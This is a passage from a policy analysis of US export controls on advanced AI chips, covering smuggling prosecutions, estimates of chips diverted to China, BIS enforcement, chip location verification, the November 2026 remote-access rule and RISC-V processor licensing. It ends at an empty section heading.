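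Megaspeed says that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business", complies with US export controls and is holding an internal inquiry. The company could have bought large numbers of chips for Chinese customers without smuggling any, because Chinese companies could often lawfully rent American chips in other countries until BIS tightened the rules in November 2026. The legal question is therefore whether particular servers left their data centres for China, which billions of dollars of purchases and a list of Chinese customers can't establish on their own.

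Nvidia's position has become harder to defend since the indictment. Huang resigned in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. In early December he told the Senate banking committee that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and promised to find out whether it had. He also said that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened with a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said his department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. But Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations.

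Huang's point about distant customers is fair for a chip that passes through several resellers, but less so for Megaspeed, because Nvidia knew the company well enough to stop supplying it in June 2025.

BIS listed the seven firms about 21 months after Super Micro blocked Megaspeed and about 17 months after Nvidia did. During that time, another server maker that checked Megaspeed's name against the Entity List would have found no match. Investigators sometimes have good reason to leave a suspect unlisted, since a listed suspect learns of the inquiry and may start using a new name, but honest suppliers then get no warning. The new listing also does not cover the seven firms' unlisted subsidiaries, because the 50 percent affiliates rule is suspended.

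### Smaller cases

Federal prosecutors have brought several other chip-smuggling cases since 2025. Three of them show how much the schemes vary in size.

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia. The group had allegedly bought them through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never sold any property. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The defendants had received nearly $3.9 million from China.

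A Texas case the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025 was about forty times larger by value. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, falsifying paperwork about the goods and their buyers. More than $50 million of the money came from China. Prosecutors charged two other men in related cases, and said that workers at one warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. President Trump opened H200 sales to China the day the case was announced. Hsu's exports were still illegal because he had no licence, but Trump's decision weakened the government's claim that these chips were too dangerous for China to have.

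The third case resembles the Super Micro one more closely. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

In all of these cases, someone in the United States or a third country allegedly posed as the buyer or arranged the purchase for a customer in China. Several of the alleged routes passed through South-East Asia, which helps explain why BIS singled out four countries there in its November 2026 rule. Sellers relied heavily on customers' written statements. Prosecutors rarely charge the Chinese end customers, because American courts can't easily reach them, so even a successful prosecution removes a supplier but leaves the demand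 in place.

The Super Micro case stands out for the alleged help from inside the manufacturer. A property company in Tampa could obtain a few hundred chips before it attracted attention, but prosecutors say Liaw and Chang got billions of dollars' worth of servers approved for a single customer while large buyers were competing for scarce chips.

In February 2025 Singapore also charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers, including Super Micro and Dell, about who would use their machines. The servers were worth about $390 million. Singapore brought the case under its own fraud law, so it doesn't have to enforce American export controls.

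### How many chips reach China this way

Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators discovered, so any estimate of the total has to add an allowance for the others. Three research groups have tried:

| Estimate | Period | Smuggled computing |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 2025 | 2024 only | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, median about 660,000 |
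| SemiAnalysis, late 2026 | Total by late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

CNAS, a Washington think tank, worked mainly from press reports and other public evidence of smuggling. Its range is very wide because Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the study, had to judge how much trade those sources had missed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, also gives a range, but it counts computing power instead of chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H100.

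SemiAnalysis's figure is in units of electrical power, which makes it the hardest to compare. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million of them. If all the chips were B200s, which use about 2 kilowatts each, it would supply only 750,000, but with the computing power of 1.7 million H100s. The real mix is probably somewhere in between.

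Much of the gap between the estimates therefore comes from what they count and over what period. The CNAS figure covers one year, Epoch's covers everything up to the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis's includes most of 2026, when newer and more powerful chips were in circulation. The methods also differ. SemiAnalysis relies on private supply-chain data, which may include deals unknown to journalists but which outsiders can't check. Such a model can overcount if it treats chips missing from known data centres as smuggled, because some may be in unreported data centres.

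The Super Micro allegations help check the estimates of total smuggling. At the assumed price of $400,000 per server, one group allegedly moved about 10,000 chips in three weeks of 2025, as many as the low end of the CNAS estimate for all of 2024. If the prosecutors are right, that low end looks too cautious, at least as a guide to later years. Reaching Epoch's median would take about a dozen buyers like Company-1, with its roughly 50,000 chips, if every chip were about as powerful as an H100.

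The highest estimates imply that many large buyers have gone undiscovered, so they deserve some doubt. But even the CNAS median for a single year exceeds the roughly 80,000 chips that Nvidia appears to have sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026. Chinese companies have probably obtained more of Nvidia's restricted chips through smuggling than through licensed sales.

### Enforcement capacity

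BIS had a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 financial year and roughly 600 employees, who enforce the controls, write the rules and process licence applications for goods ranging from chips to shotguns. The servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in three weeks were worth more than two and a half times the agency's budget for that year. The administration asked Congress for $303 million for 2026, mostly to expand enforcement, and Congress approved $235 million.

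The agency's staff shortage is worst abroad. BIS posts a few export control officers to American embassies, and when CNAS published its study in June 2025, one officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. These officers carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer exists and that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. BIS does more than a thousand checks a year worldwide, across all types of controlled items. It chooses which shipments to check by risk, so most are never checked.

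More officers would help, but the replica servers show that a shortage of officers isn't the only problem, because the Commerce Department did inspect Company-1. A visit arranged in advance gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, and surprise visits are difficult because BIS generally needs the host government's consent. Once a server is in China, American inspectors have little chance of seeing it.

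Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers that they thought might go to China. Trackers can give prosecutors strong evidence about a few shipments, but investigators could not use them to follow tens of thousands of servers. Tips from employees may be cheaper. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines.

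Deterrence also depends on penalties. Liaw, Chang and Shao could each go to prison for decades, but two of them are beyond the reach of American courts. Companies may have less to fear, judging by Cadence's penalty of 3 percent of a year's revenue. A manufacturer might hesitate to turn away a large, questionable customer if the risk is a fine of that size years later. A server maker probably fears losing access to Nvidia's chips more than any fine BIS has imposed, but that threat depends on Nvidia's willingness to cut off a company that sells billions of dollars' worth of its products.

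### Chips that report their location

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, but it has not become law. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be equipped for location verification before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with.

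GPS is a poor fit, because its signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

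maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and the chip responds within 5 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 750 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A response from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre, in which light travels a third more slowly.

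Congested networks and slow computers can only delay the reply, so they can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer. Relaying the message through a computer in Singapore wouldn't help a smuggler, because the chip in Shenzhen would still have to sign it. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is near the server, but weaker as proof that it has moved, because a slow reply might have an innocent cause. A network of trusted servers, with at least one near each large group of data centres, would reduce that problem.

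Replica servers could not pass such a test because they contain no working chip with the right key. The real servers in China could respond, but too slowly to pass. Their owners would more likely disconnect them from the internet, so the rule would have to treat a missing response as a warning and require the registered buyer to explain it. BIS would still need inspectors, but it could send them to the sites where chips had stopped responding.

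Nvidia objects to compulsory controls inside its chips. In August 2025 it argued in a statement that back doors and kill switches would give hackers a way in and destroy trust in American technology. This argument is much stronger against a kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely, than against a location check that uses a signed reply, which needn't give anyone control over the chip. Critics worry that requiring location checks would lead to requiring kill switches. Even a location check adds software that could contain faults, though, and an attacker could use a leaked database to find the largest AI data centres. Banks and armed forces that keep their computers off the internet would need some other procedure.

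The technical objections weakened somewhat in December 2025, when Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays. Nvidia offered it as an option for customers who want to monitor their own machines, so smugglers can simply not install it. A compulsory version would need protection against tampering, and chips already sold would need an update, which owners of smuggled chips would have no reason to install.

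China's likely response matters more to Nvidia's sales. When the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A location requirement would give Beijing another reason to keep licensed chips out and encourage buyers elsewhere to ask whether Washington could watch their data centres. This would hurt Nvidia, but a buyer who switches to a Chinese chip gives up a good deal of performance, and Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

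Location checks also can't prevent remote use, however well they are engineered. A company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet while hourly checks correctly confirm that the chip is still in Malaysia.

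## Renting restricted chips abroad, and the rule of November 2026

An engineer in Beijing who rents a server in Malaysia sends it data and instructions over the internet and gets back results, such as a trained model's parameters. Until November 2026, a Malaysian company usually needed no American licence to import the server's chips, and it could rent them to almost anyone.

### Why renting was lawful

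American export law covers goods, software and technology, but computing capacity is a service. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise reasoned that a foreign customer could use a program running on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

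Chinese companies could rent chips even inside the United States. The Information reported in June 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips there from Oracle. The main legal limit concerned what the chips were used for, and it did not cover an ordinary chatbot. In May 2025 BIS warned that chip exporters and cloud companies might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer's model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

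### Chinese models trained in other countries

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, and that they had done so more since the United States restricted exports of the H20 that April. Both companies also have many customers in the region, so they had ordinary commercial reasons to rent there.

The *Wall Street Journal* described a smaller case in June 2025. Four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet would have taken too long. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. The newspaper also found that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The seller was Aivres, an American server maker partly owned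 by Inspur.

Press reports give sizes for four such arrangements. The totals assume 36,000 TPP per Blackwell chip, and for the 300 servers, eight H100s in each:

| Customer | Location | Chips | Total TPP (millions) | Multiple of the November 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | 2,400 | 38 | 3 |
| INF Tech | Jakarta | 2,300 | 83 | 7 |
| Tencent | Osaka | 15,000 | 540 | 45 |
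| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 | 1,300 | 108 |

Intermediaries often stood between a chip's owner and its user. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office the Biden administration tried to limit the number of chips that each country could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country:

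- Buyers in 18 close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could import without a numerical limit.
- Countries under a US arms embargo and Macau still faced a presumption of denial.
- Every other country, from Malaysia to Switzerland, had a cap of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

Companies could avoid a country's cap by getting their own approval. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's answers to exporters, one kind of approval gave a company its own allowance in the host country, separate from the national cap. Another kind, for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, let them build in most of the world but limited each to placing 7 percent of its AI computing in any one capped country. Small buyers could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence.

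The caps would have restricted renting by making chips scarce where Chinese companies rented them. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster alone comes to 1.3 billion TPP, well above the cap for the whole country. The advantage of caps is that BIS wouldn't have needed to find out who was using each server. But the rule would also have rationed chips for Poland and India, where Chinese tenants were not the main concern.

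Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the trade-law summary *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. On 13 May, after protests from industry and partner governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the guidance of May 2026

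A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, takes a more direct approach. It would give BIS power over "remote access", alongside its existing powers over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The House first passed the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

The abandoned Diffusion Rule had reorganised the older licence requirements around its worldwide system, including the October 2023 requirement for Chinese companies' purchases abroad. After BIS stopped enforcing that system, it was unclear which of the older requirements still applied, as Morrison Foerster notes. If the October 2023 requirement had lapsed, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could have bought B200s outright for a Malaysian data centre.

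In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies did need a licence. China's commerce ministry objected on 4 June, when reporters asked about the American move to close "regulatory loopholes" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)). Whether a loophole existed is disputed. Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule "restores" earlier requirements for several groups of countries, which suggests that the text had a gap before then. But the January 2026 rule on the H200 set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which would make little sense if they needed no licence. BIS therefore has the better argument for sales after January 2026, though its case is weaker for the eight months before.

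The guidance affected only companies that wanted to own their chips. A Malaysian company could still buy the same B200s and rent them to ByteDance.

### How the November rule works

BIS ended that arrangement, at least for large customers, with a rule published and effective on 19 November 2026. BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Unusually, the BIS press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

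The central provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP to a customer headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered there. BIS reviews applications case by case.

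BIS did not need the Remote Access Security Act for this, because section 744.24 regulates the chip and treats renting as one of its uses. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely abandoned its 2009 position.

The same approach covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, and two years later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba. The new use counts as an in-country transfer, so the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The de minimis rule doesn't exempt chips that a company has built into a foreign-made server.

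Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future supplies, probably because continuing an existing service involves no new transfer for BIS to license. It is still serious for an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The second main control covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion:

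| | Section 744.24 | Five-country licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers it | Supplying over 12 million TPP to Chinese or other covered customers | Sending advanced AI chips there |
| Companies with a US headquarters or parent | Covered | Exempt, if the exporter reports the shipment |

An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its own data centre in Johor without a licence, unless it knows it will rent a large cluster there to Tencent. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence to import the chips even if all its customers are Malaysian. Japan isn't one of the five countries, so section 744.24 is the control that matters for Tencent's chips in Osaka.

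The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five. BIS also says it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and lists import restrictions among the possible consequences for them.

### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a Chinese customer can rent up to 757 of them at one data centre before the operator needs a licence. For Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is about 333. Blackwell chips such as the B200 often come in racks of 72, so a fifth rack would exceed the limit.

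A cluster of 757 chips is small by the standards of leading laboratories. DeepSeek needed 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train V3, or a little under five months on a cluster of that size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million, or more than four and a half years on the same cluster. The largest American training runs had passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. At the rate DeepSeek achieved per chip, 757 chips would need about twelve years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

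Smaller jobs fall well below the threshold. MiniMax's three weeks of reinforcement learning for its M1 model used 512 H800s, or 8.1 million TPP. A company could also pre-train a model on its own chips in China, then rent chips abroad to fine-tune it for particular tasks or test new methods. The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long, so a patient company can do a good deal of work under it. For training the largest new models, however, it comes close to a ban unless BIS grants a licence.

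### Hard cases

If Alibaba rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, it would have 7,000 chips, but no site would exceed the threshold. Section 744.24 adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The ten companies' sites wouldn't meet that description merely because they share a customer.

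Alibaba could not easily use the ten sites as one cluster, because ordinary training needs very fast connections. Researchers have trained models across distant sites with methods that exchange data less often. Participants on three continents trained INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024, but at 10 billion parameters it is far smaller than V3. If Alibaba linked the sites for such a run, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centres, though the ten operators might not know about one another. Separate sites work much better for serving users, since each can run its own copy of a model.

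It is also unclear how the threshold applies to two Chinese customers that each rent 400 H100s at one site. The rule's preamble refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in another to computing supplied to "companies". A cautious operator would count the two customers' chips together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity among the main subjects for public comment.

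Whether Section 744.24 covers a company depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not where its founders were born. TikTok has a headquarters in Singapore, but its parent is in Beijing, so a data centre has to treat it as Chinese. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. After that move, the control would not have covered it if it had no Chinese parent.

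An intermediate case is a company with a registered office in Singapore, most of its engineers in Shanghai and a Chinese founder who owns most of the shares. The founder is an individual, so the company may have no Chinese parent. The dispute would then be over which office is the real headquarters. BIS expects data-centre operators to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, so they should at least question such a customer. But genuinely moving the management abroad looks like lawful avoidance, and it costs far less than buying a data centre.

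**Running a model.** BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, and the same threshold applies to both. A Chinese company that serves a chatbot to Indonesian users from 1,000 H100s in Jakarta falls under the same control as one that trains a new model there. If an Indonesian company runs a published Chinese model on the same chips for its own customers, section 744.24 doesn't apply, because nobody supplies the computing to a Chinese company.

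The exemption for commercial recommender systems is harder to police. ByteDance can rent as many chips as it likes to choose videos for TikTok users, but the same chips can train a language model, and recommender systems increasingly use large models themselves. The power its servers draw and the data passing between them may help an operator tell the two uses apart, but customers often encrypt their work. BIS would mostly depend on contracts and customers' statements.

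### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

The November rule makes disputed claims about earlier rentals. These claims matter because BIS can penalise old violations, and an operator that now applies for a licence will probably have to describe the service it has been providing.

The 2009 and 2014 opinions are strong evidence that ordinary cloud rental was lawful, and companies relied on them for years. If the EAR had already barred the practice, BIS would have had little reason to attempt a worldwide cap, and the House would have had little reason to vote for a new power. Wiley states that US controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access before the new rule.

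BIS has a better case against some dedicated sites. According to the rule's preamble, a licence was already required to export advanced chips "for" Chinese-headquartered companies. If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 chips for a single Chinese customer, which chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and ran it with its own staff, BIS could argue that this customer was the real end user from the start. The advisory opinions concern the service of providing computing and don't settle who the end user of a custom-built cluster is. So the legality of these deals probably depends on the contracts, most of which are confidential.

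### First effects and objections

The market began to react before BIS published the rule. In early November Nvidia reportedly asked its cloud customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). On 13 November bankers said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres were on hold (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). The Megaspeed affair and the expectation of new controls must explain the slowdown before the rule.

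After the rule was published, some sellers of Nvidia chips went further than the law by telling smaller cloud companies they would get no chips if *any* capacity went to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This is understandable, because a seller can't easily check whether a customer will stay below 12 million TPP next year. But many Chinese companies may lose access to small clusters that the rule allows them to rent.

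Four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also faced delays, further reviews or missing lenders by late November, though no cancellations were reported (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, 2026, summarising Bloomberg). A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen" (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026). He also said that operators had reserved electricity early to lock in the price, so some of that capacity may have been speculative anyway. Alibaba said that the rule could affect its expansion abroad and that it was still assessing the effects (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

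Malaysia has the most to lose of the five countries. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. It had approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were operating by November. Tan (2026) points out in *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* that the exemption for American companies tilts the industry towards them.

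Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the US rules on AI chips, but said he had seen no evidence that their tenants had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 1 December he asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, because Malaysia had no proper records of them (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). His request shows a practical weakness in the rule, because BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion, but Malaysia's government says it doesn't know who has the chips.

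The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions for American companies but no limits on Chinese investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the condition required chips made by American companies in Malaysia to go only to the United States. The November rule concerns chips going into data centres and contains no such requirement, so he may have been describing a separate demand from trade talks.

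China's commerce ministry said that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). US lawmakers, by contrast, are trying to add further export controls to the annual defence bill (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026).

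BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres. The deadline for operators with large Chinese customers falls 29 days later, so many will have to apply for licences before they know whether the rule will change.

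## Processor architectures: x86 and Arm licences, and the open RISC-V standard

The November 2026 rule controls finished chips. Some members of Congress want controls to begin much earlier, with the instruction set on which a processor's design is based. They are worried about RISC-V, a free instruction set that helps Chinese companies depend less on Intel and Arm.

### Four things called an architecture

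People arguing about RISC-V often mix up instruction sets, processor designs, the files sent to a foundry and finished chips.

An *instruction set* is a document that specifies what each instruction tells a processor to do, but not how to build the circuits that do it. For example, a certain pattern of 32 bits tells the processor to add the numbers in two of its storage slots and put the sum in a third. RISC-V's basic set has about 40 instructions, and optional extensions add more, such as those for multiplication or for working on whole rows of numbers (vectors) at once.

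A *processor design*, or core, is a circuit that carries out those instructions. Its designers decide how many instructions it handles at a time, how it predicts which ones come next and how it fetches data. A processor's speed depends mostly on these choices and on the manufacturing process, so a controller in a toothbrush and a server processor can share an instruction set.

The *foundry files* contain the shapes of one particular chip for one particular manufacturing process, and the *finished chip* is what the foundry makes from them. US export law treats the four very differently:

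| | Example | Position under US export law |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The RISC-V manual | Outside the EAR once published |
| Processor design | Arm's Neoverse V2 | Licence for China above certain limits, unless the design is public |
| Foundry files | A layout for TSMC's 5-nanometre process | Licence for AI chips above the performance limits |
| Finished chip | An Intel Xeon or Nvidia H100 | Depends on performance, buyer and use |

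Under the control on foundry files, a company in Shanghai that uses American software to design an AI chip above the limits needs a US licence even to send its own files to Taiwan.

Intel publishes its x86 manuals, and the RISC-V specification is also public. Anyone may build a RISC-V processor, but patents and contracts stop other companies from building x86 processors without Intel's agreement.

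### AMD's joint venture with Hygon

AMD is one of the few companies with the right to make x86 processors. In 2016 it formed two joint ventures with a Chinese group that included Sugon, a supercomputer maker. AMD licensed them the design of its first Zen processor for $293 million plus royalties. AMD owned 51 percent of the venture that held the technology and 30 percent of Hygon, which turned that technology into chips for the Chinese market. The first Hygon processors were close copies of AMD's own, with Chinese encryption standards added. AMD later said it had briefed the US government in advance and met no objection.

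In June 2019 BIS put Sugon, Hygon and both ventures on the Entity List, citing military uses of Sugon's computers. By then AMD had decided not to license its later designs to the ventures, and the listing made that decision very hard to reverse.

BIS could stop further transfers from AMD, but Hygon kept the design it had already received. Chinese engineers had studied that design for three years, and Hygon continued to develop it. In June 2026, Hygon presented a server processor with up to 128 cores, compared with 32 in AMD's first Zen server chip (Mujtaba, 2026, *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*). Each of the new cores runs four streams of instructions at once, while AMD's run two, so Hygon has clearly done more than copy AMD's design.

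### Arm's fastest designs

Most of Arm's customers license a finished core design, and a few buy only the right to design their own cores for Arm's instruction set. Export controls have disrupted both kinds of licence.

When BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, Arm told its staff to suspend work with the company because some Arm designs contained American technology. In October, Arm decided that its current and next instruction sets were of British origin, and resumed supplies. Huawei's own cores used Arm's instruction set, so for five months its chip designers couldn't count on support for their most important licence.

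The second case concerned performance. Exporters need a licence, under a control entry shared by the Wassenaar members, for the design of a core that can produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. Arm's Neoverse N2, a server core, has two vector units that each handle two such numbers, so it is exactly at the limit. The faster Neoverse V1 and V2 handle eight per cycle. Alibaba used the N2 in its Yitian 710 server processor in 2021, but in December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not offer the V1 and V2 to Alibaba or other Chinese customers. Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would refuse the licences.

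Chinese companies therefore had good reason to want an instruction set that no supplier could withdraw, and cores that no foreign government could withhold.

### From Berkeley to Switzerland

Krste Asanović, Andrew Waterman and Yunsup Lee began RISC-V at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010 because they wanted a clean instruction set for teaching and research. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026), they did not set out to create an open standard, and other universities took little interest at first. In 2014 Asanović and his colleague David Patterson published a paper arguing that instruction sets should be free. Companies took an interest sooner than universities did, and 40 of them came to the first workshop in January 2015.

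A foundation took over the standard in 2015. In 2020 it became RISC-V International, an association based in Switzerland. The association says it moved to keep the standard independent of any one country, and CSET says one purpose was to shield it from geopolitics. The move probably protects RISC-V less than publishing the specification does. American members are subject to American law wherever the association is based, and the specification would be just as public if the association had stayed in the United States.

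China has 89 organisations in the association and the United States has 87, together 42 percent of the total, according to 快科技's *开源芯片挡不住！中美RISC-V合作反而加深* (2026). China accounts for 50 percent of premier members, the top tier, and the United States for 38 percent. China already had half of the premier members in 2022 (10 of 20), according to Pan, and it had 13 of 25 when Tencent joined, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent joins open-source chip design community RISC-V*.

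Board seats are a better measure of who governs the standard. RISC-V International listed 22 directors in November 2026. About nine came from American organisations and six from Chinese ones, including Huawei and the processor designer Phytium, which are both on the Entity List. Chinese organisations have a smaller share of board seats than of premier memberships because only some premier members may name a director, as RISC-V International's *Benefits of Membership* explains. Lower tiers also elect representatives.

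### XiangShan, XuanTie and state support

The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the development of XiangShan, probably the most powerful processor core whose full design anyone can download. The latest version scores 16.5 points per gigahertz on SPEC CPU2006, a set of standard test programs, according to Design & Reuse's *China's tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026). BIS put the institute on the Entity List in December 2022. The listing makes it harder for the institute to buy American tools but doesn't stop anyone from using what it publishes.

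Alibaba's XuanTie C950, which appeared in March 2026, is faster than XiangShan. It has 64 cores, runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz and scores more than 70 on the integer part of the same test (钟, 2026, *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU*). That is about 22 points per gigahertz. XiangShan would have to run at more than 4.2 gigahertz to reach 70, though the two scores may not cover exactly the same programs.

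The C950's score of 70, reported by Alibaba, is very good for RISC-V but less impressive among processors in general. AnandTech measured about the same score on Apple's M1 laptop chip in 2020. The test's publisher retired it in 2018.

Independent tests of chips that people can buy support a more cautious view. In *Great Expectations* (Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany used standard tests of arithmetic and memory speed to compare several RISC-V chips with Nvidia's Grace, a server processor built from the Neoverse V2 cores that Arm could not sell to Alibaba. One of the RISC-V chips was the SG2044, which uses an older XuanTie core and comes from Sophgo, the company in the TSMC case. RISC-V's vector instructions made programs much faster, but the individual chips had problems implementing them, and the researchers still saw obstacles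 to wide use in supercomputing.

The Chinese state supports RISC-V. It funds XiangShan through the Academy, and Reuters reported in March 2025 that Beijing was preparing its first national guidance to promote RISC-V chips. But it also supports other architectures. Its first list of approved processors for government computers, from December 2023, included x86 chips from Hygon, Arm chips from Huawei and Phytium, and chips with two instruction sets developed in China, but apparently none based on RISC-V.

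The Chinese market for RISC-V control chips still grew from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion in 2025, according to the research firm Frost & Sullivan, cited in *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (Zhang, 2026). Ni Guangnan, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, puts RISC-V's share of the world processor market at 25 percent. He was presumably counting chips rather than measuring their value, since RISC-V is most common in small, cheap controllers.

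### The case for restricting RISC-V

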